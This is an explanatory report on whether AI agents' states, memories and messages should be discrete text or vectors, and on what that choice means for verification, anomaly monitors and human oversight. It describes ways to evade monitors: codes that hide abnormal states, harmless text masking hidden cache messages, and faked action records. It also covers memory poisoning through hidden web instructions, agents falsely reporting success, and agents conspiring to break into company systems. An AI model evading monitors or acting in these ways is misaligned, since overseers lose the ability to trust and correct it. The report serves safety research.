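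These results all concern the worst case. They show that low precision does not make verification easy in general, but many particular networks may still be easy to verify.

### Verifying continuous networks directly

Tools already verify continuous networks without turning their states into codes. Many compute the range of values each part of the network can produce. Suppose an input lies between 0.4 and 0.6, two neurons each copy it, and the output is the difference between them. The true output is always 0, but simple range arithmetic gives anything from −0.2 to 0.2, because it treats the two neurons as if they could vary independently. Splitting the input range at 0.5 narrows this to between −0.1 and 0.1. The best tools track such relationships more closely and split the problem into cases only when they have to.

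Researchers compare these tools in a yearly competition. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe 25 sets of problems, including these:

| Network | Parameters |
|---|---|
| Stability of a simulated quadrotor's controller | 275 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 |
| Vision transformers for small images | 68,000–76,000 |
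| Steering an aircraft on a taxiway | 203,000 |
| Image classifiers for Tiny ImageNet | 3.6 million |
| VGG16, an image classifier | 138 million |

The tools attempted problems of these sizes but did not necessarily solve them, and a tool that runs out of time on a problem gets no points for it. Size is also a poor guide to difficulty. The questions about VGG16, for example, range from allowing a single pixel to change to allowing the whole image to change slightly. The transformers are tiny because their design is hard to verify. They have two or three layers and classify only about 60% of images correctly, and the questions about them allow each pixel value to change by at most 1/255. A language model with a billion parameters is more than 13,000 times as large as these transformers.

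The tools can also be wrong. The competition gives 10 points for a correct answer and takes away 150 for an incorrect one. Alsmann and colleagues warn that current tools generally assume exact arithmetic, but real computers round, which can invalidate a proof. PyRAT, which came third in 2025, does allow for rounding errors.

Direct verification has a clear advantage over the learned finite models because a successful check covers every input in the stated range, including rare ones, and doesn't depend on an average error. But most of the competition's questions concern a single pass through a network, whereas an agent acts over many steps. Some tools, including CORA and NNV, can also check a network that controls a moving system, such as a car that has to keep its distance.

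In principle, the two approaches could be combined, with a direct tool verifying the encoder and a model checker verifying what follows. But to prove that the encoder never mistakes a running pump for a stopped one, someone would have to define every possible picture of a running pump. In the taxiing problem, a second network replaces the camera and generates runway images from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers for other conditions. The tools then need to search only a range of four numbers, but the proof covers only images that the second network can produce.

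When a rule concerns a few well-understood variables, it may be easier to verify a shield than the agent itself. A shield is a small program outside the agent that blocks any action that would break the rule, such as opening the valve while the pump is running. Designers can check the shield without analysing the agent's internal state, whether that state consists of codes or vectors. But as Delgrange and colleagues note, a shield requires a model of the safety-related part of the surroundings in advance.

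## Does a discrete state make abnormal behaviour easier to detect?

To build a shield, someone has to write down in advance what the agent must not do. An anomaly detector needs only a record of normal operation, so it might catch failures that nobody foresaw. Discrete states make that record easy to keep, but turning a vector into a code can remove the evidence a detector needs.

### Scoring surprise

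A program that logs codes can look for a code that rarely occurs, or for a common code that follows an unusual predecessor. It can also look for a run that uses familiar codes in unusual proportions. The standard measure is the surprise score:

surprise = −log₂(probability)

An event with probability 0.5 scores 1 bit, and one with probability 0.001 scores about 10 bits. The program can add the scores of successive steps to get the surprise of a whole run.

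An event that never occurred in the log would have an estimated probability of zero and infinite surprise, so programs usually add a small number to every count. Suppose the log contains 992 moves from a code with eight possible successors. If the program adds 1 to each successor's count, a successor that never occurred gets a probability of 1/1,000, or about 10 bits of surprise.

A single 10-bit event isn't good evidence of trouble. An event that scores 10 bits has a probability of about 0.001, so if that probability holds at every step, the event will happen about ten times in 10,000 normal steps. A run can also be very abnormal without any single surprising step. If a code normally accounts for 5% of steps, each occurrence scores only 4.3 bits, but 40 occurrences in 100 steps would be far more than the usual five.

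### What quantization can hide

In the earlier example with four codes, the vector (0.8, 0.3) became (1, 0). Suppose that vector is normal and the agent then produces an abnormal one, (1.4, −0.4). Its nearest code is also (1, 0), so any score based only on codes is the same for both vectors. Their squared distances from the code differ, at 0.13 for the normal vector and 0.32 for the abnormal one. A detector can use this difference if the program logs the distance before the quantizer discards it, which takes one extra number per code.

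Information lost in the codes can matter even when an agent acts only on those codes. If a cracked valve gets the same code as a sound one, the agent treats both the same way, which may itself be a failure, and its codes look normal. If the agent also has a continuous path that bypasses the codes, the difference between the valves can change its actions without appearing in the codes.

Another way to recover the lost signal is to rebuild the input from the codes and compare the result with the original. *VQ-VAD* (2026), a method for detecting abnormal human movement in video, learns its codes only from normal movement. It has no codes for abnormal movement, so it rebuilds such movement badly, and it uses the size of the error as the anomaly score.

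### Experiments on images and flight data

A model's error in rebuilding its input reveals anomalies only if its codes are too limited to describe them. In *Hierarchical Vector Quantized Transformer for Multi-class Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2023), removing vector quantization from an image model lowered its detection score from 96.4 to 70.5 out of 100, because the model without it rebuilt abnormal images almost as well as normal ones.

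However, Naval Marimont and Tarroni (2020), in *Anomaly detection through latent space restoration using vector-quantized variational autoencoders*, found that a quantized model with enough codes can reconstruct anomalies too. They therefore trained a VQ-VAE on normal medical scans and a second network to predict each code from the previous ones, then scored each image by adding up the surprisal of its most unlikely codes.

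They measured the results by AUROC, the same ranking score as in the experiments with hints, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Their discrete method scored 0.97 on brain scans and 0.83 on abdominal scans, compared with 0.90 and 0.65 for an ordinary continuous autoencoder. But the test used altered scans from only four people for each body part, and the researchers had tuned their thresholds on the same scans. The gap may also have little to do with discreteness, because the continuous model had to compress each brain image into 128 numbers while the discrete one had 400 codes, and the two models used different anomaly scores.

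Since surprise and rebuilding error catch different anomalies, some detectors use both. *Deep learning-based self-supervised detection and localization of magnetic resonance imaging anomalies* (2026) makes one map of surprising codes and another of rebuilding errors, and scores each image by the total area flagged. *Weakly supervised marine animal detection from remote sensing images* (2023) combines rebuilding error with a map computed from the quantized state.

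Detection also depends on the size of the codebook. *Masked-Token Prediction for Anomaly Detection at the Large Hadron Collider* (2026) tested several sizes on particle collisions and got the best results with 512, 850 and 1,700 codes. If there are too few codes, unusual events share a code with ordinary ones, and if there are too many, even normal codes become rare.

The fairest comparison between discrete and continuous states comes from a NASA paper, *Anomaly Detection in Aeronautics Data with Quantum-compatible Discrete Deep Generative Model* (2023). Templin, Memarzadeh and colleagues looked for aircraft that lost more than 20 knots of airspeed in the first minute after take-off. They trained three autoencoders that were identical except for the top layer of the encoder and the hidden state. One had a state made of continuous numbers. The other two had states made of bits, which one model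 treated as independent, while the other learned which bits tend to occur together. The table gives averages over 16 training runs. F1 combines the two percentages into one score with a maximum of 1.

| Hidden state | Alarms that were correct | Anomalies found | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 continuous numbers | 57.9% | 77.8% | 0.663 |
| 128 independent bits | 42.5% | 59.6% | 0.495 |
| 64 bits with learned links | 56.3% | 81.7% | 0.666 |

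The two discrete models differed far more from each other than the better one did from the continuous model. On a second set of flights, without retraining, all three did about equally badly (F1 scores of 0.33 to 0.36). How well a model captures the pattern of normal states therefore seems to matter more than whether those states are discrete. But all three models scored flights by reconstruction error, so the experiment didn't test scoring by how unlikely the codes are, which is the main attraction of a discrete state.

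### Surprise inside a world model

A world model predicts the next state before the agent receives the next frame, so overseers can measure surprise without a separate detector. *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues, 2023) uses this to detect lasting changes in games and simulated robots, such as the cars in Freeway becoming invisible. At every step, the method compares the probabilities DreamerV2 predicted for its categorical variables with those it assigned after receiving the frame.

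Suppose that, after seeing the frame, the model is certain that a variable is in class A. The surprise is 0.15 bits if the model had given A a probability of 0.9 beforehand, and about 10 bits if it had given A a probability of 0.001.

To avoid choosing a fixed threshold, the researchers calculate a new one at each step by running the model with its memory erased. Suppose this version gives A a probability of 1/32 before seeing the frame (5 bits) and 1/2 afterwards (1 bit). The frame alone reduces the surprise by 4 bits, so the threshold for that step is 4 bits. A surprise of 0.15 bits would not set off the alarm, but one of 10 bits would.

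The method's false-alarm rate was at most 1% in every unchanged environment. RIQN, an earlier detector that uses a group of prediction networks, had rates of 17% to 43% in four Atari games. The new method detected the invisible cars almost immediately, but it took 53 steps on average to detect that a boxer could use only one arm. When the researchers changed the damping of a four-legged robot, the method's AUROC was only 0.51, where 0.5 is chance. RIQN sometimes detected changes sooner, but it raised many more false alarms.

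Zollicoffer and colleagues also tried other world models on Freeway, with these AUROC scores:

| World model | State | Invisible cars | Recoloured cars | Frozen cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV2 | Categories and a vector | 0.99 or more | 0.99 or more | 0.985 |
| DIAMOND | Continuous | 0.978 | 0.977 | 0.988 |
| IRIS | Discrete tokens | 0.771 | 0.876 | 0.681 |

IRIS, the most discrete model, did worst, but the scores aren't strictly comparable. DIAMOND produces images directly, so the researchers compared pixels for it instead of states. Their adaptation of the surprise score for IRIS was also experimental. They say IRIS reacted slowly because it was in situations it had rarely met in training.

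A more basic difficulty is that unfamiliar situations aren't always dangerous. *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference* (2025) assumes that a DreamerV3 agent can't be trusted to act well when its world model predicts badly, because the agent and the model learned from the same data. This precaution is sensible but can produce pointless alarms. One of Zollicoffer and colleagues' agents had learned to walk through a door from left to right, so the detector flagged the view from the other side as new. When they trained the agent from both sides, the detector's accuracy rose from 49% to 91%.

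### Markov chains for language-model agents

Researchers studying language-model agents have mostly built finite models of what the agent does rather than of its internal state. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor, originally called Pro2Guard, that represents each situation by a few yes-or-no facts. For a household robot, these might be whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away for more than ten minutes.

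The monitor counts the moves between these states in recorded runs to build a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one. In one example, the agent was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times and turned the stove on next 31 times, so that move has a probability of 16.8%. A model checker then calculates the probability that the agent will stay safe from each state. If that probability falls below a chosen threshold, the monitor either stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt.

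The monitor predicts known dangers rather than measuring how unusual behaviour is. Leaving the kitchen with the stove on may be common but still risky. The monitor can therefore catch habitual mistakes that an anomaly detector would accept as normal, but it can't warn of a danger that nobody described.

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues tested ProbGuard on simulated household tasks with an agent based on GPT-4o-mini:

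| Monitor | Threshold for staying safe | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stops the agent | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stops the agent | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stops the agent | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stops the agent | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warns the agent | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Warnings gave the best compromise, cutting unsafe runs by about two thirds while keeping four fifths of the completed tasks. Stopping the agent at the same threshold prevented more accidents, but the agent completed only one task in ten.

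In a separate test with a simulated self-driving car, the monitor predicted every violation. At a threshold of 0.3, it raised no false alarms on safe drives, but in three of the seven scenarios the warning came less than a second before the violation. Higher thresholds gave warnings up to 39 seconds ahead, but the false-alarm rate rose to 75% at 0.5 and 100% at 0.7.

Each chain came from only 30 recorded runs. The researchers calculate that the household tasks would need between 530 and 100,000 runs to guarantee, with 95% confidence, accuracy to within 10 percentage points for every safety rule they can express. Even that guarantee would assume that the chosen facts contain everything relevant about the past. If none of them records whether an agent has read a password file, the chain will give the same forecast whether or not the agent has read it. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) addresses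 part of this problem by testing whether a chain fits an agent's recorded runs and putting uncertainty ranges on its predictions.

Bigger tests are possible with existing data. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) evaluates monitors for multi-step safety rules on public collections that include 36,700 recorded runs and 483 attack sequences.

None of this requires a discrete internal state. The self-driving car used both neural networks and hand-written rules, and ProbGuard received only facts about the car's situation. An agent that reasons in vectors still takes actions that a program can log, such as calling a tool to send an email. *TraceAegis* (2025) likewise looks for anomalies in sequences of tool calls and their results.

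Failures don't always show in action logs, though. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) notes that many detectors look for an unusual pattern of steps, such as a loop, but a run in which the agent leaves something out looks ordinary. It also cites an experiment on agents that wrongly report success, in which no combination of five language-model judges and five prompting methods had an AUROC above 0.65. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) also reports that between 39% and 58% of the alarms from mainstream agent monitors concerned safe runs.

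### Detectors for continuous states

A detector for vectors can measure how far a vector is from normal ones or estimate how probable it is. The most common distance is the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much each direction normally varies. If one number in the vector usually varies by 1 and another by 0.1, a deviation of 0.5 is unremarkable in the first and extreme in the second.

A density-based detector fits a probability distribution to normal vectors and flags improbable ones. If the normal vectors form a single bell-shaped cloud, it ranks vectors in the same order as a detector that measures distance from the average. The rankings differ when normal vectors form several groups. For example, if an agent either writes code or answers emails, a vector halfway between the two groups is close to the overall average but may be very improbable.

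*Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, 2026) compared these approaches on language models' activations. The detectors learned from safe text and had to recognise harmful requests, hateful language and attempts to bypass safety training. Across the five larger models (8 to 26 billion parameters), the Mahalanobis distance had an average AUROC of 0.893 and a Gaussian mixture had 0.903.

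Both detectors are weaker in practice than these averages suggest. With the false-alarm rate set at 5%, the distance detector caught 41% to 64% of the unsafe cases, depending on the model, and the mixture caught 38% to 73%. A probe trained on labelled unsafe examples caught at least 90%. Suppose 100 of 10,000 cases are unsafe and a detector catches 60 of them. A 5% false-alarm rate on the other 9,900 would produce 495 false alarms, so nearly nine in ten alarms would be false.

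The detectors also performed poorly on unfamiliar harmless text. When Chen and colleagues added two new types of safe text, the AUROC of one of their own distance-based methods ranged from 0.27 to 0.75, so on some models it tended to rank safe cases as more suspicious than unsafe ones. Adjusting the scores with 1% of the unsafe data and 1% of the new safe data raised the AUROC to at least 0.96. But this adjustment requires examples of unsafe data, which an anomaly detector is supposed to work without.

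Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested a case closer to a hidden change in behaviour. They trained models to answer correctly when the prompt contained certain names and to use a faulty rule when it contained others. They first gave the detectors only easy questions with the first kind of name, then tested whether the detectors could recognise the faulty mode on harder questions.

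With Llama 3.1 8B, the Mahalanobis distance scored 0.741 on average, a method based on distances to neighbouring points scored 0.762, and a density estimate from a trained network scored only 0.581. A discrete score, which counts the active sparse autoencoder features that were never active in normal data, reached 0.737. Its results across tasks and layers were almost perfectly correlated with those of the Mahalanobis distance (0.99). In this experiment, counting new features picked up much the same signal as measuring distances, although the model itself remained continuous. No detector worked on every task, and several were nearly perfect at arithmetic but close to guessing on questions about city populations.

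No study in this group trains the same agent with a discrete state and then a continuous one while holding everything else equal. Templin and colleagues come closest, but their models monitor aircraft and don't choose actions. A proper test would use two agents with similar abilities, model their normal states equally well, and compare the detectors at the same false-alarm rate.

### How discretized inputs hid their weaknesses

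Discretization can make a system seem safer than it is, as happened in image recognition. Researchers wanted to protect classifiers against adversarial examples, which are images with tiny changes that cause wrong answers. Attackers usually find these changes by following the gradient. One defence, thermometer encoding, replaced each pixel's brightness with a row of zeros and ones. With ten levels, a brightness of 0.37 becomes 1110000000. A slightly different brightness usually gives the same row, so the gradient is zero and doesn't show the attacker how to change the image.

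A classifier that combined thermometer encoding with adversarial training (training on attacked images) kept about 80% accuracy on small photographs under a gradient-based attack. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) reported that its accuracy fell to 67% on images designed to fool a different classifier, which had adversarial training but no thermometer encoding. This attack used less information about the classifier but did more damage, which suggested that the encoding hid the gradients without removing the weakness. Under stronger attacks, the combination did worse than adversarial training alone, which kept 50% accuracy.

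*Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) argues that other ways of rounding pixels are also unlikely to protect classifiers of such photographs. Rounding removes a small change within a level but magnifies a small change that crosses a boundary. For example, moving from 0.39 to 0.41 changes the row of digits. Wider levels leave fewer boundaries but can make images of different things identical.

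A detector that reads codes could also pass a test only because the quantizer blocks the gradient that the attack relies on. To make an abnormal state look normal, an attacker only has to keep it nearest to a common code, as with (1.4, −0.4), and many such states exist even if a gradient-based search misses them. Testers should use a substitute gradient, such as the straight-through estimator that trains VQ-VAEs, and try attacks developed on a copy of the agent without codes. Neither Zollicoffer and colleagues nor Wang, Poskitt and colleagues tested their monitors against an attacker who knew how they worked.

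## Should agents keep memories and send messages as text or as vectors?

An agent may act on a note it saved weeks ago or on a message from another agent, so overseers need to know what its memories and messages contain. Most agents still use text for both. *Loss of Oversight*, a 2026 report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues based on interviews with 25 experts, lists memory among five sources of evidence for overseers. In a summary of the report, Taylor warns that future systems might store memories as vectors or keep changing their weights between sessions, which could undermine oversight.

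### Memories as text

The simplest symbolic memory is a text file in which an agent keeps instructions and lessons from earlier tasks. When a long task fills the context window (the text a model can read at once), the program around the model replaces the older text with a summary that serves as memory, a step called compaction. Some agents keep entries in a database and retrieve those that fit the current task. Others use a knowledge graph, which stores facts as links such as "Dana → manages → payroll server", so that a program can follow one fact to the next.

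The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) describes agent memory as a loop of writing, managing and reading. Overseers can step in at any of these points. They can check an entry against fixed rules before the agent stores it. *Adaptive Memory Admission Control for LLM Agents* (2026) does this partly by looking for supporting evidence in the conversation the entry came from. Later, overseers can search the entries for a name, compare today's version with last week's, or delete a false entry.

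Overseers can also trace an action back to a note if the agent's program keeps suitable records. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) proposes saving a record whenever information enters the prompt, gets summarised, moves into memory or leads to an action. Each record lists the sources of the information and includes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the content changes. It also includes the previous record's hash, so nobody can remove a record from the middle of the log without being detected.

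Suppose an agent reads a web page that contains a hidden instruction and saves the instruction as a note. A week later, it retrieves the note and emails a customer list to a stranger. An overseer can use the records to trace the email to the note and the note to the web page. The records prove that the note was in the prompt when the agent sent the email, but not that the agent relied on it.

### What text does not solve

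A readable memory can still leave out something important. Shah and Kathrotia cite a test in which compaction kept, on average, only 17% of the constraints users had set. Copying the constraints into a separate list before compaction preserved most of them. On a set of software repairs, replacing old tool outputs with placeholders worked as well as having a model summarise them, and cost less. Rewriting a memory therefore seems to do more damage than shortening it.

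Rewriting can also make a note sound more authoritative than its source. "A visitor said the backups could go" might become "The backups can be deleted". Researchers tested 49 combinations of memory systems and models for this problem and found it in 48. Labelling each memory with its source's level of authority eliminated the resulting unauthorised actions. Keeping old notes can also hurt performance. In tests where facts changed and then changed back, agents that kept every note did worse than agents with no memory.

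Attackers can plant an entry in an agent's memory without having access to that memory. In one experiment that Shah and Kathrotia describe, a web agent read a single manipulated product page, saved the instructions hidden in it, and later recalled them on other websites.

An overseer can't understand some notes, such as "same fix as last time," without reading earlier ones, and an agent's words may also drift from their usual meanings. The volume of text makes oversight harder still. Shah and Kathrotia estimate that a million runs a day, each with a thousand records, would produce about half a terabyte daily, not counting the texts the records refer to. People can't read that much, and *MemDefrag* (2026) points out that models tend to overlook material in the middle of long texts.

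Deleting text from a prompt doesn't always remove its effects, because the model's key-value cache may still hold vectors computed from it. In 63 cases that Shah and Kathrotia cite, an agent abandoned a line of work and its program removed the text from the prompt, but the server kept the cache. The leftover cache changed a protected decision in 25 of the 63 cases, and rebuilding the cache fixed every case.

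### How well can auditors check text memories?

Shah and Kathrotia tested their records on 240 multi-step runs, half of which contained a planted fault, such as a dropped constraint or a memory that had lost its source. They compared the records with two ordinary kinds of log:

| Log | Faults detected | False alarms | Faulty step identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard trace of the agent's steps | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
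| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| New records, checked by fixed rules | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
| New records, with all checks | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

The last figure fell to 48.3% without the information about where each piece of text came from. The fixed rules missed only constraints that a summary had lost by rephrasing them. These scores are probably higher than an overseer would get in practice, because the researchers planted six kinds of fault that their records were designed to reveal. On an earlier benchmark of failures in teams of agents, the best of three methods found the responsible step in only 14.2% of cases.

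A language model can also screen memories before the agent reads them. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) includes auditors that do this, removing content that seems manipulative, toxic or incoherent. But a false memory can look sensible. In *When Successful Collaboration Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026), an auditing agent caught planted information mainly when it contradicted something the agent could work out, and much less often when it concerned specialist medical knowledge.

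Overseers can also search an agent's memories for the cause of harm it has done. *MemAudit* (2026) presents a method for finding and removing suspicious memories, but warns that the method can delete useful entries and miss some poisoned ones. An unrelated benchmark, also called *MemAudit* (2026), tests how much information about 50 simulated users can be recovered from an agent's memory. This checks for missing information, which an auditor who looks only for bad entries won't notice.

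All these auditors are programs or language models. Nobody seems to have made comparable measurements of how well people audit agent memories, or of how much worse any auditor does when the same memories are stored as vectors.

### Memories as vectors

The most direct way to store a memory as vectors is to save activations. A program can keep the key-value cache that a model computed while reading a manual, then load it for the next task so the model doesn't have to reread the manual.

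A second network can also learn to compress a passage into a few memory vectors. The program inserts these into the model's input next to the embeddings of ordinary words. If a question has five words and the memory has two vectors, the model receives seven vectors, only five of which correspond to words. *ElasticMem* (2026) notes that earlier methods often give every passage the same number of vectors, and proposes giving more to passages that help with the task.

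The survey *The Latent Space* (2026) argues that vectors are especially useful for agents that work with images, because turning a screen into words loses its layout and small details. But an agent could avoid that loss by keeping the screenshot itself, which a person can also look at. Shah and Kathrotia cite an agent that saved every screenshot on disk and reloaded a limited number of them. It did better than a version that remembered only summaries.

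*MemGen* (Zhang, Fu and Yan, 2025) describes a memory that is generated when the agent needs it. The language model stays frozen. Whenever it writes a punctuation mark, a small trained add-on called the trigger uses the model's hidden states to predict whether a memory would help. If so, a second add-on, the weaver, turns those hidden states into vectors, usually two to eight. The model then continues writing with these vectors as extra context. The agent's past experience is stored in the weaver's weights, so there is no list of entries to search.

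The researchers compared MemGen with text memories and with training the model directly. These are percentage scores for Qwen3-8B:

| Method | Household tasks | Trivia | Coding | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 58.9 | 52.2 | 49.1 | 79.8 |
| MemoryBank (text) | 70.4 | 60.6 | 56.4 | 80.4 |
| ExpeL (text) | 79.0 | 65.5 | 57.2 | 77.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, no memory | 85.6 | 76.2 | 73.4 | 83.5 |
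| MemGen with reinforcement learning | 90.6 | 80.7 | 76.2 | 88.2 |

MemGen's large lead over the text memories is misleading because they didn't benefit from reinforcement learning. Its lead over the fourth row, a fairer comparison, is 3 to 5 points. The agent also answered faster with MemGen, taking 24% to 94% as long as the model without memory.

When the researchers decoded the memory vectors into text, they got strings that people couldn't read, although similar memories often shared an ending such as "_pick" or "_check". They learned more by removing groups of similar vectors. The agent made more planning mistakes without one group, and more errors with tools and answer formats without another. An overseer could use this method to find out roughly what a group of memories does, but not what a particular memory contains.

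*NextMem* (2026) tries to train vector memories so that a decoder can rebuild the original text from them. Overseers could then search the decoded text. They would still need to check whether the agent uses anything else stored in the vectors, since a vector can hold information that the decoder doesn't turn into text.

### Memories in the weights

An agent can also remember by changing its own weights while it works, which is called test-time training. In the simplest version, the model adjusts its weights as it reads so that it predicts each piece of text a little better. The agent can then drop the text from its context window, because the weights now store some of its content. An overseer who compares the weights before and after sees small changes to a huge number of values. Restoring the old weights removes the memory along with everything else the agent has learned since.

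Sheffield and colleagues are more concerned about a version that also trains the model in advance to make updates that will be useful later. This could teach the model to store unfinished reasoning in its weights and resume it at the first layer. They consider this version less worrying than feeding hidden states back at every step, as Coconut does, unless the updates are very frequent. They don't count ordinary training between tasks as part of an agent's hidden reasoning, but it can still give an agent memories that nobody can read, which is why Taylor also warns about it.

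### Messages as vectors

Sending a message as text takes time because the sending model writes it one token at a time. *Cache-to-Cache* (Fu, Min et al., 2025) avoids this delay by sending the model's key-value cache instead. Both models read the same question. A trained network, the fuser, then combines their caches layer by layer and adds the result to the receiver's cache. A learned switch for each layer controls whether anything is added. The receiver answers from the combined cache. Both language models stay frozen, and they can come from different families.

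The receiver in the main experiments was Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model. The table gives its average accuracy on four sets of multiple-choice questions:

| Sending model | No message | Text message | Cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 37.0% | 42.6% | 48.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 37.0% | 42.4% | 46.6% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 37.0% | 45.8% | 48.8% |

With the first sender, answering a question from one question set took 0.45 seconds using a cache and 1.6 seconds using text. Writing the text message took 1.3 seconds, while combining the caches took 0.09 seconds.

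Most of the gain in accuracy doesn't seem to come from the other model's knowledge. When Fu and colleagues used a second copy of the receiver as the sender, the receiver still averaged 46.4%, keeping about 9.5 of the 11 points it gained with Qwen2.5-0.5B as the sender. The fuser had 478 million parameters and was trained on 500,000 examples, whereas the text messages involved no extra training. But training the receiver on the same examples without a sender raised its average only to 41.5%, so the extra training doesn't explain the whole gain.

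*Think Before You Speak* (2026) presents CacheFuse, which takes a weighted average of two models' caches and needs no trained fuser. It improved the receiving model's performance and sometimes did better than either model alone. But it works only if the caches have the same dimensions, and the tests used only Qwen3 models, which share a tokenizer.

*Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) describes LatentMAS, a system that removes text from both the agents' reasoning and their messages. A planner, a critic, a refiner and a solver work in turn. As in Coconut, each agent feeds its last hidden state back in as its next input, here for up to 80 steps, but a fixed matrix first makes the state resemble a word embedding. The agent then passes its whole cache to the next agent, which places it in front of its own. Only the solver writes text. The method needs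 no training, but all the agents must have layers of the same shape.

This table compares LatentMAS with the same four agents working in text, both using Qwen3-14B. Token counts are the average total the team generated, and times are for a complete run of each test.

| Test | Accuracy, text | Accuracy, vectors | Tokens, text | Tokens, vectors | Seconds, text | Seconds, vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
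| GSM8K (school maths) | 93.8% | 95.2% | 3,324 | 644 | 3,729 | 1,952 |
| MedQA (medicine) | 80.3% | 80.7% | 3,444 | 1,841 | 4,142 | 1,420 |
| HumanEval+ (coding) | 81.1% | 86.5% | 5,934 | 2,042 | 4,062 | 1,285 |
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 63.3% | 66.7% | 32,092 | 10,593 | 4,554 | 1,149 |

The savings in time and tokens are large, but the gains in accuracy are mostly small. On AIME 2024, which has 30 problems, the difference is one problem. Across all 24 comparisons with Qwen models working in this order, accuracy rose by about 1.5 points on average.

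It would help overseers if agents could reason in words and use vector caches only for their messages. Zou and colleagues tried this with Qwen3-8B, and it didn't improve accuracy. The agents scored 90.1% on GSM8K and 71.2% on MedQA, compared with 92.3% and 75.0% for agents that used text throughout.

LatentMAS has a "debug mode", in which each agent also writes a text answer from the same context that it uses for its hidden reasoning. The researchers checked this text by hand for 100 maths problems. It was correct in 77 of the 80 cases where the team's final answer was right, and contained an error in 18 of the 20 where the final answer was wrong. They conclude that the text is a reliable guide to the hidden reasoning, but the agent writes it separately instead of translating its vectors. The same model would tend to get the same problems right or wrong both ways, even if its steps were different.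 The test is also weak evidence about an agent that has something to hide, which could write harmless text while passing on other information in its cache.

Fu and colleagues suggest that sending caches could improve privacy because it exposes less of the content as text. The messages would then be as hard for an overseer to read as for an eavesdropper.

### Why shallow models can form a deep system

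Vector memories and messages can join several short computations into a long one that nobody can read. Suppose ten agents work in turn, and each can perform 2,000 steps in sequence before it writes a word. If each agent passes its final hidden state to the next agent's first layer, the team can perform 20,000 steps in sequence without producing any text. If the agents send text instead, each message is readable, and the team's opaque serial depth, the longest sequence of steps it can perform without readable output, stays at 2,000.

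Vector memories can extend the chain of opaque computation from one task to the next. Sheffield and colleagues find them somewhat less concerning than Coconut because the loop runs more slowly. Text notes and summaries don't extend this chain.

Agents can pass each other a lot of information through shared caches with little increase in depth, because depth measures the number of steps in sequence, not the amount of information exchanged. Suppose the agents are copies of a 24-layer model and pass on their caches layer by layer. Information in a cache can only move up through the layers, between agents as within one model, so the longest chain is still 24 layers, however many agents take part. But each agent may receive thousands of vectors that no one has read. Redwood Research acknowledges that agents could communicate in worrying ways through shared caches while depth hardly increased.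 LatentMAS does have a high depth, but because of its hidden reasoning, not its cache sharing. If three agents take 40 steps each, they form a chain of about 120 forward passes.

Sharing caches within a single model can also make a reported depth misleading. *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth*, a September 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, discusses looped models in which early loops can read what later loops stored for previous tokens. In a model with four loops, information from the fourth loop for one token could enter the first loop for the next. After 1,000 tokens, the chain could be 4,000 loops long, but a company that reported only the depth per token would report four. Sheffield and colleagues agree that depth in such a design grows in proportion to the length of the text. The post points out that public reassurances about the depth of GPT-6 Astra leave out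 how its cache is arranged and whether the figure covers one token or a whole text.

Sheffield and colleagues note that their depth measure also doesn't register a switch from text to vector messages between agents if each agent already reasons at length in vectors. That switch would matter a great deal to overseers, because the text messages may be the only part of the team's work that people can still read.

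## Should AI labs prefer discrete states for agents?

For agents built on language models, the practical choice is between text and vectors. A private code, such as the 64 symbols of Abstract Chain-of-Thought, is discrete too, but an overseer learns nothing from reading it. Safety researchers who want discrete states therefore argue for text in particular. Their case has five premises:

1. Overseers rely heavily on states they can read.
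2. In current agents, those states are text.
3. Moving agents' reasoning, memories and messages into vectors would take most of that reading away.
4. No other tool can replace it yet.
5. The safety that text protects is worth the capability that labs give up for it.

Anyone who accepts all five premises should want labs to keep agents' states in text, at least for now. Each premise is open to a serious objection, and some of the critics work at the labs.

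### Do overseers depend on what they can read?

In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), describes chain-of-thought monitoring as the company's main bet for checking how its models behave in situations they weren't trained for. Training scores the results of a model's reasoning, not the reasoning itself, so the model has no direct incentive to leave a bad plan out of its chain of thought.

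Investigators also use agents' written reasoning. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) reports that OpenAI agents conspired over several days in 2026 to get into computer systems belonging to OpenAI and to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research helped investigate. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a September 2026 commentary on LessWrong, quotes Greenblatt as saying that the investigators relied heavily on the agents' written reasoning. Greenblatt thinks agents that could reason at length in vectors could have faked a record of their actions much more easily.

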